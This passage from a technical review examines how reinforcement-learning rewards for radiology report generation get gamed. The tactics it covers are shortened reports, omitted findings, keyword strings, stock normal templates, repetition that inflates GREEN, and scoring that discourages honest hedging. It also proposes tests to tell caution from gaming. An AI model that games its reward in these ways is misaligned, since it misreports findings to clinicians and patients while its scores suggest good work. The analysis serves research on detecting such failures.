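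| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | GREEN | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 209 |

After training on RadGraph F1, the reports were less than half as long. The average report was about one and a half times the length of the sentence "There is no focal consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax". RadGraph F1 rose by 1.1 points, while CheXbert micro F1 fell by 14.9 and GREEN by 5.6. Gundersen and colleagues see "strong signs of reward hacking". They don't report precision and recall separately, so we can't be sure that omissions caused the drop in CheXbert F1, but it's hard to think of a better explanation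 when the reports are so short.

This model has the lowest RadGraph F1 of the four trained models, which is odd because a model that games its reward should score very well on it. The explanation may partly be that the training reward was the "complete" version of RadGraph F1, while the evaluation used the more lenient "partial" version, so the reward may have risen by more than 1.1 points. Alternatively, training may have got stuck on short reports that scored a little better than average and never reached the longer ones that score much better.

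The arithmetic of F1 is not a simple explanation for the brevity either. At an F1 of around 0.2, adding an entity should raise the score whenever its chance of matching exceeds about 10%. But a RadGraph match depends on wording as well as content, so many true statements may not have even a 10% chance of matching.

*REVA-PO* (2026) describes a different fault with the same reward. A sampled report that strung together common medical keywords earned a higher RadGraph F1 than a readable and more useful one. Training on RadGraph F1 again improved that score, but the resulting models did worse on the other measures than models trained on BLEU-4, a word-overlap score. Developers who watch only for reports that are too short would miss this failure.

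Reports can also get shorter without getting worse. Training on RadCliQ cut the average length by 17% and improved every score in the table. The gains in CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1 are unsurprising, because RadCliQ has components built on both tools, but GREEN is not part of RadCliQ and still rose from 29.1 to 32.7. Gundersen and colleagues warn that models can raise GREEN by writing longer reports. This casts some doubt on the slightly higher GREEN scores from training on BERTScore and GLEU, but it makes the RadCliQ gain more convincing, since those reports became shorter. When they applied RadCliQ to a general-purpose model with no radiology fine-tuning, its long reports also shrank within a few steps, which they attribute to the penalty for unwanted statements.

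Performance improved less on rare findings than on common ones. In the general-purpose model, RadCliQ training raised CheXbert micro F1 from 35.3 to 47.4 but macro F1 only from 20.4 to 22.3. In the fine-tuned model, it raised macro F1 from 30.5 to 33.4, still below the 39.2 of LLaVA-Rad, an existing radiology model that the fine-tuned model beat on micro F1. The fine-tuned model had this weakness before reinforcement learning, and the reward slightly reduced it.

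### Omissions that a label score can't register

A label score doesn't depend on an effusion's side or size, or on whether it has grown since last week.

In *CLEAR*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with radiologists to define five attributes that a report should convey about a condition beyond its presence: whether it is new, how it has changed, how severe it is, where it is, and what the radiologist recommends. Five radiologists helped annotate 100 MIMIC-CXR reports for these attributes across 13 of the CheXpert conditions. CheXbert gives the same label to a mild, improving effusion on the right and a severe, worsening one on the left, although they differ on at least three of the five attributes.

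A label can also cover several diseases or devices. In the mapping that *CheXthought* (2026) uses to convert detailed findings into CheXpert labels, "lung opacity" includes infiltrates, interstitial lung disease and pulmonary fibrosis, and "support devices" includes breathing tubes, pacemakers and metalwork in the spine. A model that mentions one catheter and omits a misplaced breathing tube still gets the label right. For comparison, *Extracting and Learning Fine-Grained Labels from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used 457 labels to cover the range of findings in about 233,000 chest X-ray studies.

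In an example from Chen, Jin and colleagues' *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation via Hybrid Natural Language and Clinical Reward Learning* (2026), the radiologist had described a stable enlarged heart, scoliosis and an old deformity of the left collarbone. Their model, trained mainly on a label reward, reported the enlarged heart and some stock negative findings but omitted the scoliosis and the collarbone deformity. Chen and colleagues present the model's report as a success because the older model they compared it with had called the heart size "borderline".

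The older model had also left out the scoliosis and the collarbone, so the label reward did not cause those omissions. But correcting them would have barely raised the new model's reward. CheXbert has no label for scoliosis, and text similarity, which could have slightly rewarded mentioning it, made up only 10% of the reward.

The missing word "stable" is different because Chen and colleagues' model received only the current X-ray and could not determine whether the heart had changed. Rewarding it for describing change would have encouraged guessing, so a model with one image should leave out the comparison.

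### Terms that vanish without any reward

Models can lose clinical vocabulary before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 60,000 chest X-ray examples, half from women and half from men. They then had it write reports for test images from a balanced set of 2,000, changing only the decoding method, which is the rule for choosing words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, and beam search looks for the most probable sequence. Four other settings added some randomness to the choice of words.

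Only 0.3% of the reports generated with greedy decoding were distinct, or about six reports for 2,000 patients. With beam search, 0.5% were distinct, compared with 82% of the radiologists' own reports. The two decoding methods used between 22 and 38 different terms, about 5% of the vocabulary in the reference reports.

To see which terms had gone, Parikh and colleagues used words that are more common in reports about one sex. For each word $w$ they compared its share of all words in women's reports, $p_F(w)$, with its share in men's, $p_M(w)$:

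$$s(w)=\log\frac{p_F(w)}{p_M(w)}, \qquad z(w)=\frac{s(w)}{\text{standard error of } s(w)}.$$

A word counted as erased if $|z|$ was above 2 in the radiologists' reports and below 1 in the generated ones, and the shift was statistically significant. Greedy decoding erased 32 words and beam search erased 35, in each case nearly all of the words strongly linked to one sex. The erased words included "mastectomy" and "AICD", the abbreviation for an implanted defibrillator.

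The usual scores gave no warning.

| Decoding | BERTScore | Distinct reports | Erased terms | New sex associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.78 | 0.3% | 32 | 0 |
| Beam search | 0.78 | 0.5% | 35 | 3 |
| Slightly random (temperature 0.3) | 0.76 | 36.3% | 17 | 41 |
| More random (temperature 0.7) | 0.73 | 97.1% | 4 | 45 |

Choosing a decoding method by BERTScore would favor one that gives thousands of patients the same handful of reports. Random sampling restored the vocabulary, but not necessarily in the right reports. "Pneumothorax" has no link to either sex in the radiologists' reports, but it was strongly associated with men in the model's low-temperature reports. Parikh and colleagues found milder repetition in LLaVA-Rad. On the same dataset, 46% of its greedy reports were distinct, compared with 91% of its sampled ones, but the text-similarity scores differed by no more than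 2%.

The experiment is limited as evidence about label rewards because it involved no reinforcement learning and the scores that stayed high measure text similarity. Parikh and colleagues used CheXbert to represent the words for BERTScore, but they did not compute CheXbert F1, which might well have been low because 2,000 patients shared six reports. Their measure also counts a word as erased if the model still uses it but does so equally often for both sexes, and they say clinicians need to confirm that the erased terms are meaningful omissions.

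Changing only the decoding method raised the number of terms this model erased from 4 to 32. A comparison of reports before and after reinforcement learning therefore needs to use the same decoding method for both, or it may blame the reward for omissions that greedy decoding caused. A label score would be a poor safeguard against losing these terms. If a report omits a defibrillator and names no other device, it could lose the support devices label, but CheXbert has no label for a mastectomy.

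### Caution or gaming?

Low recall can be a reasonable choice. Liu and colleagues point out that doctors in intensive care usually order an X-ray to confirm a strong suspicion, which calls for a report with high precision. Screening, by contrast, needs high recall. On this view, their label-reward model reported only findings in which it had fairly high confidence, and a hospital that wanted higher recall should have used a reward that favored it.

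Chen and colleagues built a model on this idea. The clinical part of their reward is

$$R=\lambda\cdot\text{precision}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{recall},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. During training they drew $\lambda$ at random for each example and fed it to the network as well, so that a single model learned the whole range of behaviours. Afterwards, raising $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1 increased precision and reduced recall, and F1 peaked at $\lambda=0.3$. The trade-off that Liu and colleagues got by accident had become a setting for the user.

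A doctor can lower the threshold of a classifier that outputs probabilities, but an ordinary report generator has no such setting. If a written report omits a fracture, the reader can't tell that the model assigned it a 30% chance. The threshold in the 2019 model followed from a formula that Liu and colleagues had picked for other reasons, and they discovered the effect on recall in their results.

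The reward formula also does not determine how much a model leaves out. Chen and colleagues' starting configuration had a precision of 0.392 and a recall of 0.335. Adding the clinical reward raised precision to 0.590 but left recall at 0.330, even though recall carried 70% of the weight at the setting they report, $\lambda=0.3$. They then kept the reward and changed the training method, scoring each report relative to four others sampled for the same image. Recall doubled to 0.656, and precision was 0.505. The low recall in the first attempt therefore came from training that failed to find the higher-reward behaviour, not from the reward itself.

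A model may also omit a finding because training gave it little chance to learn it. GRPO has a training signal only when the checklists sampled for one image earn different rewards, and Vosoughi and colleagues counted how often this happened. Rewards differed in 42% to 48% of the groups for edema and effusion, but in only 2% to 4% for pneumothorax, lung lesion and fracture. After training, the model still almost never marked the rarest findings as present. Caution doesn't explain these omissions, and it may not explain the near-zero recall on rare findings that *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) reports in several chest CT models.

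*SelfCue* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that low recall always comes from too high a threshold for reporting findings. This chest CT method raised recall from 0.338 to 0.452 with one pair of models. The reports mentioned different abnormalities, but no more per scan than before. The original model had been reporting the wrong findings, and a lower threshold would have added false alarms without correcting that.

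One way to separate these explanations is to sample many reports for each image, before and after reinforcement learning, and count how many assert each finding. Zhao and colleagues use sampling to distinguish threshold behaviour from candidate coverage, which is whether the right findings appear in any of the samples. If an omitted fracture still appears in five of 32 reports, and mostly for patients who have one, the model can still detect it, and a lower threshold would bring it back. If the fracture appears in none of the reports, lowering the threshold will not recover it. The two models should also be compared at the same number of asserted findings. The later model would match the earlier one in that comparison if it had only become more cautious, and would do worse if it had lost some ability to detect findings.

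A second check uses matched patients. Vosoughi and colleagues paired X-rays whose labels agreed on every finding except one. Before training, their model marked the differing finding as present in 28.7% of the cases that had it and 27.0% of those that did not, so it could barely tell them apart. After training, the rates were 40.4% and 30.8%. The gap grew from 1.7 to 9.7 points, whereas a lower threshold alone would have raised both rates by about the same amount. The model had therefore become better at detecting findings as well as more likely to report them. For a model that reports less after training, the same calculation would show whether its threshold had risen or it had become worse at detecting findings.

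By these standards, much of what happened in Liu and colleagues' 2019 experiment looks like caution. Precision rose within individual labels, from 0.487 to 0.683 for pleural effusion and from 0.453 to 0.640 for lung opacity, whereas dropping findings at random would have left it unchanged. Caution is a less plausible explanation for the labels that the model never used, such as fracture, because it reported none of the 2,617 fractures present.

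The RadGraph F1 result is harder to defend. Without separate figures for precision and recall, we can't rule out that the model was being cautious and gave up recall for precision. But every other score that Gundersen and colleagues measured got worse, and the three other rewards produced higher RadGraph F1 with reports about twice as long. It's hard to think of a clinical setting that would call for the shorter reports.

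The most direct evidence of gaming would come from findings that the labeler doesn't cover. A model that has only become more cautious should omit the findings it is least sure of, whether or not the labeler covers them. If scoliosis and old collarbone injuries disappear from the reports during training while covered findings of similar frequency and difficulty remain, the likely cause is the reward. Researchers could test this by counting the findings the labeler doesn't cover before and after reinforcement learning, using the same decoding settings. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Gundersen and colleagues report such a count.

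## Uncertain findings and the reward for committing

An X-ray often shows that something is wrong without showing what it is. A hazy patch at the base of a lung could be collapsed tissue or an infection, and a radiologist who writes "may represent atelectasis, infection not excluded" tells the doctor to keep both in mind. Label scores give a model little reason to write such a sentence. Under the Clinically Coherent Reward, hedging never has a higher expected reward than the better of the two alternatives, asserting the finding or leaving it out. RadEval's CheXbert F1 gives a hedged statement the same score as a firm one.

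### What a hedge tells the reader

Hedges are common in chest X-ray reports. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched 276,778 MIMIC-CXR reports for 35 hedging terms and found 155,542 uses, or about one for every two reports. Nearly half were "likely", "may" or "appears".

*Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports* says radiologists hedge because of diagnostic doubt and difficult cases, but also because they fear legal trouble or want to soften bad news. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes appropriate statements of uncertainty from evasive ones. Some doubt remains in almost every study because radiological reasoning is probabilistic, but an evasive report leaves the referring doctor unsure what to do.

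The degree of doubt in a report is informative when radiologists choose their words carefully. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, the more certain a report sounded, the more likely the patient was to have appendicitis. Reviewers cut the share of indeterminate reports from 15.5% to 12.0% by reassessing only the wording, not the scans, so some of the original vagueness came from loose language rather than hard cases.

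Readers don't always agree on what a hedge means. *Communication in radiology* cites a study in which radiologists and referring physicians agreed poorly when they ranked 15 terms by certainty. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, got better agreement by comparing phrases in pairs. They had four language models judge which of two sentences sounded more certain, and used the judgments to rank 42 phrases from "most likely" to "less likely". On average, the six doctors who tested the ranking agreed with it on 78% of 50 pairs. The most common hedge in the data was "or", as in a choice between two diagnoses.

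### Four ways to score "uncertain"

CheXpert and CheXbert have a single uncertain class, so they can give the same label to a finding that is probably present and one that is probably absent. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) points out that CheXpert provides no probabilities and that rule-based labelers recognise only explicit markers such as "possibly".

A scoring script then has to decide what the uncertain label is worth:

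- **Positive.** This is the default in RadEval's CheXbert script.
- **Negative.** *VisualCheXbert* (2021) tests this convention alongside the positive one when comparing report labels with image labels.
- **A separate class.** Smit and colleagues scored CheXbert this way, and RadEval's script has an optional mode that keeps uncertain labels apart.
- **Dropped.** A script can leave a finding out of the score when a report is uncertain about it.

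The choice of how to count uncertain labels matters most for the findings that radiologists hedge most often. The table uses the CheXpert labels that Smit and colleagues tabulated for 190,460 Stanford reports. The last column gives the share of positives that are hedges when a script counts uncertain labels as positive.

| Condition | Positive | Uncertain | Share that are hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
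| Pneumonia | 4,647 | 15,907 | 77% |
| Consolidation | 12,977 | 24,345 | 65% |
| Atelectasis | 29,818 | 29,832 | 50% |
| Edema | 49,725 | 11,746 | 19% |
| Pleural effusion | 77,028 | 9,565 | 11% |

Neither of the two simple conventions matches the images well. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) compared labels extracted from reports with labels for the X-rays themselves. CheXpert and CheXbert reached a weighted F1 of at most 0.55 under either convention, while VisualCheXbert, a labeler built to predict the image labels from the report, reached 0.73.

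CheXbert labels hedged findings fairly well, but not reliably when the sentences are difficult. On the MIMIC-CXR test set, it got 46 more uncertain labels right than CheXpert and only three fewer than a radiologist. *High-Fidelity Pseudo-label Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.798 for CheXbert on uncertain findings in a different test set. In 100 cases chosen for difficult uncertainty or negation, an expert judged CheXbert correct on only 60.5% of uncertain findings, compared with 81.2% of negated ones.

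CheXbert can label a finding uncertain even when the report doesn't hedge. In an example from Smit and colleagues, a report describes the contours of the central chest as "unchanged", and CheXbert labels enlarged cardiomediastinum uncertain. They consider this correct, because the sentence doesn't indicate whether the central chest was enlarged before. RadEval's default then turns that label into a positive, so a model can earn credit for an enlarged central chest by writing that the contours are unchanged.

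### Why a hedge never wins under the Clinically Coherent Reward

Let $b$ be the probability of disease that Liu and colleagues assign to an uncertain label, 0.5 in their paper, and let $q$ now be the expected positive state of the reference report, with an uncertain label counted as $b$. A positive statement still earns $q$ on average and silence or denial $1-q$, while a hedge earns

$$bq+(1-b)(1-q).$$

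The reward for a hedge is a weighted average of the rewards for silence and a positive statement, so it can't exceed the larger of them. With $q=0.3$ and $b=0.5$, the reward is 0.7 for silence, 0.5 for a hedge and 0.3 for a positive statement. The rewards tie only at $q=0.5$, where all three are equal.

Choosing a better value for $b$ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a phrase means a 30% chance of disease, the scorer sets $b$ to 0.3, and the model uses the phrase only when $q$ is 0.3. The hedge is then as accurate as it could be. It still earns only 0.58, compared with 0.7 for not mentioning the disease.

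If the reference is uncertain about a finding and $b$ is 0.5, every possible statement about that finding gets a reward of 0.5. A model therefore gets the same reward for asserting pneumonia, denying it or copying the radiologist's "pneumonia cannot be excluded".

Omissions in the reference reports lower $q$ further. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared reports from the CheXpert dataset with radiologists' readings of the same images. The reports had left out 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis, 14 of 32 enlarged hearts and 16 of 142 effusions. The first two counts are small, but they illustrate how the reward can discourage accurate reporting. If a model correctly gives atelectasis a 60% chance of being present, and reports mention 62% of such cases, then $q$ is only about 0.37. The model then earns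 more by leaving atelectasis out than by writing "probably atelectasis", which would accurately reflect the 60% estimate.

### The incentive under other conventions

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the reference asserts a finding, a 20% chance that it hedges, and a 60% chance that it denies the finding or doesn't mention it. With $b=0.5$, $q$ is again 0.3. The table shows the expected reward under Liu and colleagues' formula and, for the other conventions, the probability that the two labels agree. The last row treats denying a finding and not mentioning it as one class.

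| Treatment of uncertain labels | Firm positive | Hedge | Silence or denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically Coherent Reward | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Counted as positive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Counted as negative | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Separate class | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Under micro F1, the convention for counting hedged findings in the reference can change whether the model should report the finding. At a score of 0.57, the model should report it if the chance of a match is above about 29%. That chance is 40% when uncertain counts as positive, so the model should report the finding, but 20% when uncertain counts as negative, so the model should leave it out.

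Counting uncertain as positive also means that the reward doesn't depend on whether the model hedges the findings it mentions. If two sampled reports differ only in that one has "pneumonia" and the other has "possible pneumonia", and CheXbert labels both correctly, they get the same score. Supervised fine-tuning, the KL penalty and any other reward terms then determine how certain the report sounds.

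Scoring uncertain and positive findings the same could do real harm with pneumonia. If the reference reports resemble Stanford's, about three in four of their pneumonia "positives" are hedges. A model that asserts pneumonia in those cases gets full credit, although the radiologist did not commit to the diagnosis. Adding "pneumonia cannot be excluded" to a report also earns as much as a diagnosis whenever the reference contains either.

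When uncertain counts as negative, a hedged finding earns the same reward as an omitted one. Hedging a finding the model would otherwise leave out therefore doesn't risk a false alarm, but it doesn't increase the reward either.

Dropping findings that the generated report hedges creates a stronger incentive. A hedge then removes a possible miss from the F1 calculation, so it is always at least as good as silence. A firm statement does better than a hedge only if

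$$\frac{2q}{1+q}>F1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q>\frac{F1}{2-F1},$$

where $q$ is now the probability that the reference asserts the finding. At an F1 of 0.57 the threshold is about 40%, and the model should hedge everything below it, including findings that are almost certainly absent.

Of these conventions, only treating uncertain as a separate class can specifically reward a hedge. If the reward is simple agreement with the reference label, the model does best to hedge when uncertain is the most likely reference label. But it is then predicting the radiologist's wording, which may not match its own doubt. For example, a radiologist may hedge because the patient's history is missing, while the model is unsure because it reads that kind of image poorly.

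### Hedging before and after reinforcement learning

Few studies have directly measured whether label rewards discourage honest hedging, so the claim rests more on this derivation than on experiments. The most relevant count comes from Chen, Yu and colleagues, who compared 200 test reports by radiologists with their model's output at different stages. The figures are uses per 1,000 words.

| Term | Radiologists | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO | After GRPO without the grounding reward |
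|---|---|---|---|---|
| "appears" | 2.03 | 4.34 | 8.11 | 6.65 |
| "suggestive of" | 0.49 | 2.17 | 4.74 | 2.77 |

These hedges became more common, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the derivation, because the model had been deliberately trained to hedge. For supervised fine-tuning, a language model had rewritten sentences in about 1,300 reasoning examples to include a term from a fixed list of hedges, followed by an instruction to re-examine part of the image. GRPO then rewarded agreement with CheXbert's labels, along with format, coherence and grounding. The grounding reward is zero if the model never re-examines the image, so it may have encouraged the hedges that come before re-examination.

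That can't be the whole explanation, because both terms also became more common without the grounding reward. If the label reward counted uncertain mentions as positive, the extra hedges would not have lowered it, and the result would fit the derivation. The output also includes the model's reasoning, where hedges affect the reward less directly than in the report itself. "Appears" is also a weak sign of doubt, since "the heart appears normal" means nearly the same as "the heart is normal".

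The model hedged more after GRPO, but its hedges didn't clearly match the evidence better. GPT-4o rated this match from 1 to 5 in 50 outputs from each version. The average rose from 2.38 after supervised fine-tuning to 2.56 after GRPO, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of that size.

*CURV* (2025), whose reasoning examples Chen, Yu and colleagues adapted, includes the quality of uncertainty expressions in the reward and reports that this quality improved during training. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach hedging when the reward includes it, but it doesn't show what effect a label score alone would have.

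A cleaner experiment would train copies of one supervised model on label rewards that differ only in how they treat uncertain mentions. Researchers would then count the hedges for each finding in the final reports and check how often the hedged finding was present. Hedges should become rarer under the Clinically Coherent Reward, but they could become rarer or more common under F1 with uncertain counted as positive.

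### Scoring rules that pay for honest doubt

The Clinically Coherent Reward favours commitment because the expected reward is linear in $p$, the probability of disease that a statement expresses, and so is highest at one end of the range of $p$. A proper scoring rule is curved so that the expected reward is highest when $p$ equals $q$.

Squared error is the simplest example. Each statement receives a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the reference is positive and 0 if it is not, and a hedge counts as $p=0.5$. At $q=0.3$, the expected reward is 0.70 for silence, 0.75 for a hedge and 0.30 for a positive statement. Hedging is now the best choice when $q$ is between 25% and 75%. This reward could be computed from existing labels. Rabaey and colleagues' method of mapping hedges to probabilities could replace the single value with a finer scale.

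Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, used another proper rule, the logarithmic score, to train a model that states its confidence as a number from 0 to 10 after the report. With the confidence $\hat p$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is proportional to

$$s\log \hat p+(1-s)\log(1-\hat p),$$

where $s$ is the report's GREEN score. They trained with GRPO but updated the model only on the confidence tokens, so the reward gave it no direct reason to change the report.

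Before training, the model was highly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and measured quality) of 0.642. Training reduced this error to 0.106 and raised the correlation between confidence and GREEN from 0.136 to 0.431. The correlation is more informative, because a model could get a very low calibration error by giving every report the same confidence, equal to the average quality.

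Confidence in individual sentences was harder to learn. The calibration error fell from 0.438 to 0.239, which is still large. Keeping only sentences with a confidence of at least 8 raised the share that the reference supported from 42% to 56%, but discarded two thirds of the sentences. Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead of deleting them, because some of them are correct.

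The training target was GREEN, an automatic score, so the model learned to predict that score rather than whether the report was true. When three raters assessed 50 reports, the model's confidence correlated at 0.27 with their average ratings, up from 0.07 before training but still too weak for a doctor to rely on.

Uncertainty can also be estimated from outside the report's text. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures how consistent a model's sampled reports are in meaning, and improved factuality scores by 10% by rejecting the most uncertain 20% of reports. A label reward could undermine this method too. A supervised model that gives a finding a 30% chance may mention it in some of its sampled reports, but one fully trained on the Clinically Coherent Reward would omit it from all of them, so the method would detect no uncertainty about that finding.

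## Templates, repetition and word lists that satisfy the labeler

Besides leaving out findings or hedges, a model may raise its score with text that depends little on the image, such as a stock normal report, a sentence it has already written, or a string of words that the scoring program detects. The evidence differs for each. Stock reports are common in models that never had a label reward, while padding has grown in models tuned on GREEN. The clearest example of a high-scoring word list may not have come from a model.

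### Stock reports in chest CT

*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* measures how often four published chest CT models reuse their own text. It uses scans from CT-RATE, a collection of 25,678 chest CT studies, and the labeler RadBERT, which marks 18 findings. On 1,564 test scans, a model called CT-CHAT wrote the same report 452 times (28.9%), while the radiologists' most common report appeared 13 times (0.8%). CT-CHAT's repeated report describes an entirely normal chest. Another model, SAMF, also had a stock report describing an entirely normal chest, which made up 20.8% of its output. Six distinct reports made up 80% of SAMF's output, compared with 1,204 for the radiologists.

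A count of identical reports misses templates whose wording varies a little, so the paper adds other measures. Effective vocabulary is the number of words, or pairs of neighbouring words, that would give the same variety if a model used them all equally often. If $p(g)$ is the share of word pair $g$ among all pairs in the model's reports, then

$$\text{effV}_2 = 2^{H_2}, \qquad H_2=-\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g).$$

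Four pairs used equally often give an effective vocabulary of 4. If one pair makes up 97% of the text and the other three make up 1% each, the effective vocabulary drops to 1.2, although a simple count would still give four.

Similarity to normal reports measures how close a generated report is in meaning, rather than wording, to real reports from scans with none of the 18 findings. A text encoder turns each report into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the generated report's vector and the average vector of the real reports. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

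Rare-finding recall is the average recall over the rarest quarter of the 18 findings. The paper compares it with recall over the commonest quarter.

| Reports by | Most common report | Distinct reports | Effective word pairs | Similarity to normal | Recall, rarest quarter | Recall, commonest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.8% | 96.9% | 2,402 | not given | 1.000 | 0.999 |
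| CT-CHAT | 28.9% | 20.1% | 392 | 0.877 | 0.035 | 0.207 |
| SAMF | 20.8% | 1.2% | 271 | 0.918 | 0.000 | 0.187 |
| Reg2RG | 0.3% | 95.3% | 528 | 0.923 | 0.088 | 0.195 |
| HULU-Med | 0.7% | 99.2% | 1,393 | 0.845 | 0.058 | 0.300 |

Even the six least common findings, which include an enlarged heart, each occur in 7% to 11% of the scans. HULU-Med reported an enlarged heart in about one of the 164 scans that showed it. SAMF and Reg2RG never mentioned fluid around the heart, which was present in 112 scans.

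Reg2RG and HULU-Med almost never repeat a report word for word, yet they miss rare findings nearly as often as CT-CHAT does, so checking only for duplicates would not have revealed the problem. Reg2RG's reports are also the most similar to normal reports, which suggests that it rewords the same normal content from patient to patient. This similarity is hard to judge, though, because the paper gives no figure for the radiologists' reports, and most sentences in those reports also describe normal anatomy.

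All four models also missed at least 70% of the common findings, so rarity explains only part of the problem. The image features contained the information. A simple classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.512 on features from HLIP, the strongest of the paper's three image encoders, while a model trained to write reports from the same features reached 0.193. Moving from the weakest encoder to the strongest raised the classifier's score by 0.127 but barely changed the report writer's.

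Some of this behaviour is the caution described earlier for omitted findings. In a further test, the researchers compared a report writer built on HLIP with a separate detector using the same features. The writer kept 31% of the detector's correct findings and 15% of its false alarms. It dropped far too much, but it was about twice as likely to keep a correct finding as a false alarm. These figures only partly support the paper's claim that the writer's high precision comes from suppression rather than selective accuracy.

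Decoding may also contribute. The paper's default temperature is 0.2, which leaves little randomness in word choice. Parikh and colleagues' chest X-ray model repeated itself far less when they made its word choice more random.

### What a label reward adds to a template

The four CT models learned to predict the next word of radiologists' reports, so their templates did not come from a label reward. This training leads models to write stock normal sentences because those sentences are common and a missed nodule changes only a few words. Whether reinforcement learning strengthens the template depends on the reward formula.

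Rewarding accuracy would strengthen the incentive to write a normal template. The scans have an average of 3.43 of the 18 findings, so a report that denies all 18 gets 81% of the labels right. Rewarding F1 would counter that incentive because the CT list has no "No Finding" label, so a normal template has no correct positives and scores zero on every abnormal scan. On chest X-rays, however, CheXbert's "No Finding" label gives the template a perfect score for every normal study.

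Even if the reward disfavors the template, training may fail to remove it. GRPO learns only from differences in reward among the reports sampled for one image, so a group of identical reports provides no training signal. If the model writes the template 90% of the time for a given scan, all eight reports will be the template in 43% of groups. At 99%, the figure is 92%. One correct departure is enough to provide a signal. If one report in eight names an effusion that is present and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about +2.6 and theirs about −0.4. A model that still occasionally departs from the template can therefore recover quickly, but it may not recover once it writes only the template.

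Rewarding F1 can also produce a template of common abnormalities. In the Stanford reports, lung opacity was positive in 49% and pleural effusion in 40%. Both rates are well above the threshold for reporting a finding, which is about 29% when micro F1 is 0.57. A model that can't read an image at all should therefore report both findings to raise its expected score. The similarity measure above would miss this template because it measures drift towards normal reports, but effective vocabulary and the share of the most common report would reveal it.

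Experiments with label rewards give some evidence about the normal template but little about the abnormal one. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, training with a CheXbert F1 reward raised the model's recall and precision. Drifting towards normal reports would have lowered recall, and adding common findings to every report would normally have lowered precision.

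Training went worse in *REVA-PO*, where runs with a reward based on CheXpert F1 consistently collapsed early. The paper attributes this to the wide spread of CheXpert F1 among the reports sampled for one image, which it says makes the updates noisy. This explanation is incomplete because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a wider spread doesn't produce larger advantages. The paper also doesn't describe the reports that the collapsed model wrote, so the collapse may have been unrelated to templates.

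An easy, direct test would be to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same decoding settings, on the most common report's share of all generated reports, the effective vocabulary and the recall of rare findings.

### Repetition under GREEN

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that a reward causes padding. In *CheXalign*, they used GREEN to choose between reports instead of feeding the score to a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each image, they sampled four reports from CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter chest X-ray model, and kept the ones with the highest and lowest GREEN scores. They then trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred report more likely relative to the rejected one, and with four related methods.

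They trained several versions with each method and first kept the one with the highest GREEN score on validation data, so GREEN influenced the result through both the training pairs and the choice of version. The table gives the average report length in words for the versions chosen by GREEN and for those chosen by a length-controlled score. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words.

| Training method | Chosen by GREEN | Chosen by length-controlled GREEN |
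|---|---|---|
| None (original CheXagent) | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| LC-DPO (DPO with a length term) | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO (a variant meant to overfit less) | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO (rates single reports as good or bad) | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO (adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning) | 63.1 | 63.1 |

DPO made the reports two and a half times as long. Hein and colleagues read the output and found that most of the extra length was repetition, either verbatim or slightly reworded. The original model's reports were about as long as the radiologists', so the excess length appeared during tuning.

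Repetition could raise a report's GREEN score because the score is matched findings divided by matched findings plus significant errors. A report with three matches and two errors scores 3/5, or 0.60. If it repeats two of its correct statements and the language model behind GREEN counts them again, the score rises to 5/7, or 0.71. Repeating a false statement could add an error instead, so the best sentences to repeat are the ones most likely to be correct. In chest X-ray reports, those are often stock negatives such as "There is no pneumothorax". This explanation is inferred from the formula, since Hein and colleagues don't report how GREEN counted the repeated statements.

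The formula also favours guessing. Let a report have $m$ matches and $n$ matches and errors together, and let the model add a finding that has probability $q$ of being in the reference. A correct guess turns a missing-finding error into a match, so the score becomes $(m+1)/n$. A wrong guess adds an error, which gives $m/(n+1)$. If all these errors count as clinically significant, the guess raises the expected score when

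$$q>\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

A report with one match and three errors scores 0.25, and its threshold is one in six. That score is typical, since the original CheXagent averaged 0.249 on MIMIC-CXR. A report with three matches and two errors scores 0.60, and its threshold is one in three.

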